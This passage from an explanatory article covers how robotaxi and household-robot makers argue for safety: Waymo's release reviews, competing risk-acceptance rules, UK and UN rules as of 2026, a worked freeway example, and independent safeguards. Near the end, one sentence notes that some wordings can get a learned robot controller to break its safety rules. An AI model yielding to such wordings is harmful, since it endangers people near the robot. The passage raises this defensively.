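A specialist in each method reports on the new release, and a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation. Waymo's Safety Board then decides whether to release the software and on what terms. It can rule out driving in dense fog, introduce the release gradually, cap the fleet's mileage or allow fewer miles in some cities than in others.

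A mileage cap limits the harm from a fault that testing missed. A fault that causes one serious crash every 2 million miles would cause about five in 10 million miles, but an average of 0.1 in 200,000. The fault could still go unnoticed, because the fleet would have a 90% chance of driving those 200,000 miles without a serious crash, and the company might then raise the cap.

Waymo doesn't combine the criteria in a formula, because Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet add up such different risks. All the criteria have equal rank. One poor result seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted releases.

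The paper leaves out the targets. It calls for industry and regulators to agree on what to measure before setting minimum values, and Waymo (2025) says companies have no consensus on how to judge readiness. An outsider can therefore learn that Waymo compares its rate of stranded cars with a target, but not what the target is or whether a release met it. All nine authors worked for Waymo. A separate team writes the safety case and another reviewer checks it for bias, but they are also inside the company. The independent audit that Waymo cites covers only its remote assistance.

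Outsiders can check some of the results of a safety review. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes suggests that its review works well for common dangers. But the software that drove past school buses and into closed lanes presumably passed the same review, so the review has missed foreseeable situations.

### Three rules for accepting a robot

A safety case also needs a rule for deciding how much risk is acceptable. One rule, positive risk balance, requires the robot to cause less harm overall than the humans it replaces would. Another, absence of unreasonable risk, requires that no remaining risk be unacceptable under what the car industry's standards call "valid societal moral concepts". A third, in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, requires the robot to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

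A robot can pass the first rule and fail the other two. Suppose average drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, careful and competent drivers have 60, and a robot has 70. Twelve of the robot's crashes come from a known fault that makes it enter closed lanes. The company has a fix ready but has delayed installing it.

| Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | 70 crashes against 100 | Pass |
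| Careful and competent driver | 70 crashes against 60 | Fail |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | 12 crashes from a fault the company could correct | Fail |

Installing the correction would reduce the total to 58, and the robot could then pass all three.

Each rule has a weakness. A positive risk balance is the easiest to measure, but it allows a robot to drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The careful driver is a better standard for judging individual decisions, but nobody has measured such drivers' crash rate, so the figure of 60 is invented. Absence of unreasonable risk can account for dangers that don't show up in a total, but someone has to decide which risks are unreasonable. In the US, the company usually decides first, and a regulator may disagree after an incident.

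### The law in late 2026

The UK act combines two of the rules. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* explains that the government must write safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles match careful and competent drivers and that their use makes British roads safer overall. Ministers will use the principles both to decide whether to authorise a vehicle and to assess the self-driving fleet each year.

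British law already holds human drivers to the standard of a careful driver, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous* that this standard is higher than that of the average driver.

The UK government published ten draft safety principles for automated vehicles in June 2026. They include obeying temporary restrictions such as roadworks, responding safely to instructions from emergency services, and operating only within the vehicle's design limits, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026). Vehicles must also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users. Any comparison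 with human drivers must use data from similar places and circumstances.

The draft describes behaviour and sets no numerical targets. The trade association techUK supports this approach in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026). Without such targets, regulators don't need to know a careful driver's crash rate, but they will have to judge whether many different actions were careful enough. Clinch and Chamberlayne criticise the draft for not expressly covering cyber resilience, data collection or monitoring, though other parts of the law may cover them.

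The principles are not yet in force. The consultation closed in September, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a government letter to a parliamentary committee, gives late 2027 as the date for the full regulatory framework.

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules has used a similar benchmark since 2020 in its regulation on cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. In January 2026, a working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving and sent it forward for a vote in June. The draft would require manufacturers to submit a safety case, undergo an audit of how they manage safety, and report how their vehicles perform in service. The UK standard is consistent with the UN's rules, according to the government letter.

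The US federal system relies more on correction after release. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues note that the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" comes from the legal definition of vehicle safety. In 2021, Waymo proposed to the regulator that companies prepare a detailed safety case and certify it themselves. Federal regulators have not generally required this before driverless cars go on the road. States can require their own permits, which is how California could ban Waymo from its freeways in November.

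### Koopman's objection to averages

Koopman and Widen argue that a better average safety record than human drivers doesn't make a robot acceptably safe. A person who has driven for 30 years without a crash is still negligent if they run a red light and injure someone. In their view, a company should owe other road users the same care, so it cannot defend a reckless manoeuvre by pointing to the crashes its fleet avoided elsewhere. They also object to reducing total harm in a way that puts more risk on vulnerable people, and to leaving a known defect uncorrected on the grounds that the fleet still does better than human drivers.

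The problem with uncorrected defects becomes worse as robots improve, because the safer a fleet is, the more crashes its makers could allow from faults they could easily fix. If human drivers have 100 crashes and a robot has 20, a company could leave a fault that causes another 79 and still have a positive risk balance.

Supporters of early release reply that refusing a net gain leads to more deaths. Waymo cites RAND's model to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology. In the invented example with 70 crashes, suppose the fleet drives the distance in a year and the correction takes six months to develop. The robots would have 35 crashes in that time if they stayed on the road. Average drivers would have 50 in their place, so grounding the fleet would cause 15 more crashes.

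A company can often avoid this choice by withdrawing the robots only where the fault matters. Suppose the 12 crashes all happen on a tenth of the fleet's miles, and the other 58 are spread evenly across all its miles. If average drivers take over that tenth, then over six months they have five crashes and the robots have 26 on the remaining roads. The total of 31 is lower than if the whole fleet were running or grounded.

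The dispute is harder to settle when engineers can't isolate the fault. A regulator could reasonably let a fleet with a large net benefit keep driving while its maker works on a correction. But the regulator should set a deadline, because otherwise the maker could cite the benefit indefinitely to excuse the fault.

Koopman and Widen would require a robot to meet each of these demands separately, however good its average is. Waymo also considers individual events, and Favarò and colleagues reject a choice between judging events and judging averages. But Waymo weighs its criteria together and publishes no fixed limits, so outsiders can't tell whether a serious failure on one criterion would stop a release or whether good results elsewhere could outweigh it.

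### Extending a robotaxi service to freeways

Suppose a company already runs driverless cars on a city's streets and wants to add the freeways. Its new top claim might be that the car can drive without a human and without unreasonable risk on this city's freeways, at up to 65 mph, day and night, except in snow.

Some of the existing evidence still applies at higher speeds. The company has tested the same computers, brakes and protection against hackers, and it has shown that its staff can monitor a fleet and suspend service. The evidence that the software can recognise other vehicles partly applies, but engineers have to test the software again at longer distances, because a car braking at 0.5 g needs about 86 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with about 13 metres from 25 mph.

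Waymo's crash record on city streets transfers poorly to freeways. Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes on those streets than the human benchmark predicts. Crashes between vehicles at junctions account for 389 of the 841, and crashes with pedestrians and cyclists for another 142. These two kinds make up 63% of the benefit, and both are rare on freeways. For crashes that are more typical of freeways (rear-end and sideways collisions between vehicles, and single-vehicle crashes), Waymo had 102 where the benchmark predicts 309. This 67% reduction is encouraging, but it was measured on streets with slower traffic than freeways.

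The fallback also needs new evidence. A car that stops in its lane on a quiet street is usually a nuisance, but on a freeway a lorry could hit it at full speed. For this reason, one of Waymo's release criteria considers improper stops near high-speed routes separately. The company would have to show that its car can reach the shoulder or an exit after a sensor fails, first in simulation and on a closed track, and then on freeways with a trained driver aboard.

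Closed lanes are an obvious defeater. The company might answer that its maps list planned closures, that the software recognises cones, and that a written rule stops the car from overtaking police vehicles that are holding back traffic. But maps don't include a closure that began five minutes ago, cones may be missing, and the software has to recognise the police car before it can apply the rule.

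The company should test this part of the argument by counting closures instead of miles. A million freeway miles without a wrong entry means little if the cars passed only 50 closures. To support a claim of less than one wrong entry per 1,000 closures, the cars must pass about 3,000 closures with no wrong entries, or about 4,700 with one. The closures also have to vary, because passing 3,000 tidy rows of cones in daylight would reveal little about how the cars handle a police traffic break at night.

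Before the service starts, the company needs to decide what will trigger action. Otherwise, managers under commercial pressure may dismiss each incident as too minor to act on. The thresholds here are invented.

| Measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Closures that the car recognises late | More than one in 200 | Avoid freeways with planned roadworks |
| Stops in a moving traffic lane | More than one per 100,000 miles | Halve the weekly mileage |
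| Entries into closed lanes | One | Stop freeway driving in that city and find the cause |
| Entries after a correction | One | Withdraw the freeway claim in every city |

Late recognition gives the earliest warning, because the car may still avoid the lane. Withdrawal is required if a car enters the lane after the company has declared the fault corrected, because that casts doubt on the company's tests as well as its software. Before resuming, the company should explain why its earlier evidence was misleading and pass a new test that would have exposed the fault.

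*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring the cars after release to check whether they meet the measures the company used to approve them. Waymo has not published a condition for withdrawing its cars from freeways. If it had applied the condition in the table, it would have ended freeway service after the first closed-lane incident of autumn 2026, preventing up to 10 of the 11 incidents.

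Such a strict trigger can send passengers back to human drivers after an incident that harmed nobody. It therefore suits driving into closed lanes, where people may be on foot, better than it suits most other faults. A company could reasonably allow more late exits or missed turns before withdrawing a service.

### Robots whose tasks nobody can list

The freeway claim specifies where, how fast and in what weather the car will drive. A company selling a general-purpose household robot can't list all the robot's tasks, because its owner may ask for anything from folding laundry to repairing a lamp. The company can't list every hazard either. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that is told to clean a kitchen and mixes bleach with ammonia, which produces a poisonous gas.

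The company also cannot yet show a positive risk balance. Nobody records how many hours people spend cooking or tidying without hurting anyone, so there is no human accident rate to compare with the robot's. The company could instead compare the robot's behaviour with that of a careful helper, or argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. Both arguments depend more on judgement than a comparison of crash rates does.

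Sinha and colleagues expect such a safety case to rely heavily on evaluation before release. They suggest combining simulations, written questions about hazards and a limited number of trials on real robots, because real tests of dangerous situations could hurt people. But a robot whose model correctly answers a question about the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia may still pick up the wrong bottle. A simulator trained on recordings may make poor predictions about situations the recordings don't include.

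The company can instead limit the harm the robot could do during any task. If a motor physically cannot press harder than a set force, engineers can measure that force without knowing whether the robot will be making a bed or washing a dish. Soft padding, a low top speed and a limit on the weight the robot can lift work in the same way. The safety case relies more on these safeguards in a home because the company has so little evidence about what the learned controller will do there.

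Separate safeguards can make a low accident rate much easier to demonstrate. Suppose the controller attempts a dangerous movement in one task out of 10,000, and a separate safeguard fails to stop one such movement in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous movement gets through once in 10 million tasks. By the rule of three, showing this rate by testing the whole robot would take about 30 million tasks without a failure. Testing the parts separately would take about 30,000 tasks for the controller and 3,000 dangerous movements for the safeguard.

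The company's figure assumes that the safeguard and the controller fail independently. If they use the same camera, glare could blind both. If half of the controller's dangerous movements happened when the safeguard was also blinded, about one in 20,000 tasks would end in a dangerous movement, 500 times as many as the company claimed. A good safeguard therefore has its own sensors, or needs none, and can cut the power without relying on the controller. It should also ignore spoken instructions, because some wordings can get a learned controller to break its safety rules.

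Physical limits won't keep a robot from mixing cleaning products. Sinha and colleagues note that automatic safeguards against such mistakes may need as broad an understanding as the robot has. Such a safeguard would probably require a second learned model, which could fail in the same situations as the first if both were trained on similar data.

For these hazards, the company may have to limit the robot to fewer kinds of tasks. It could start with laundry and tidying, keep medicines and cleaning products behind locks the robot cannot open, and block the robot from using the stove. The company could then add one kind of task at a time, with new evidence for each, much as a robotaxi company adds roads.
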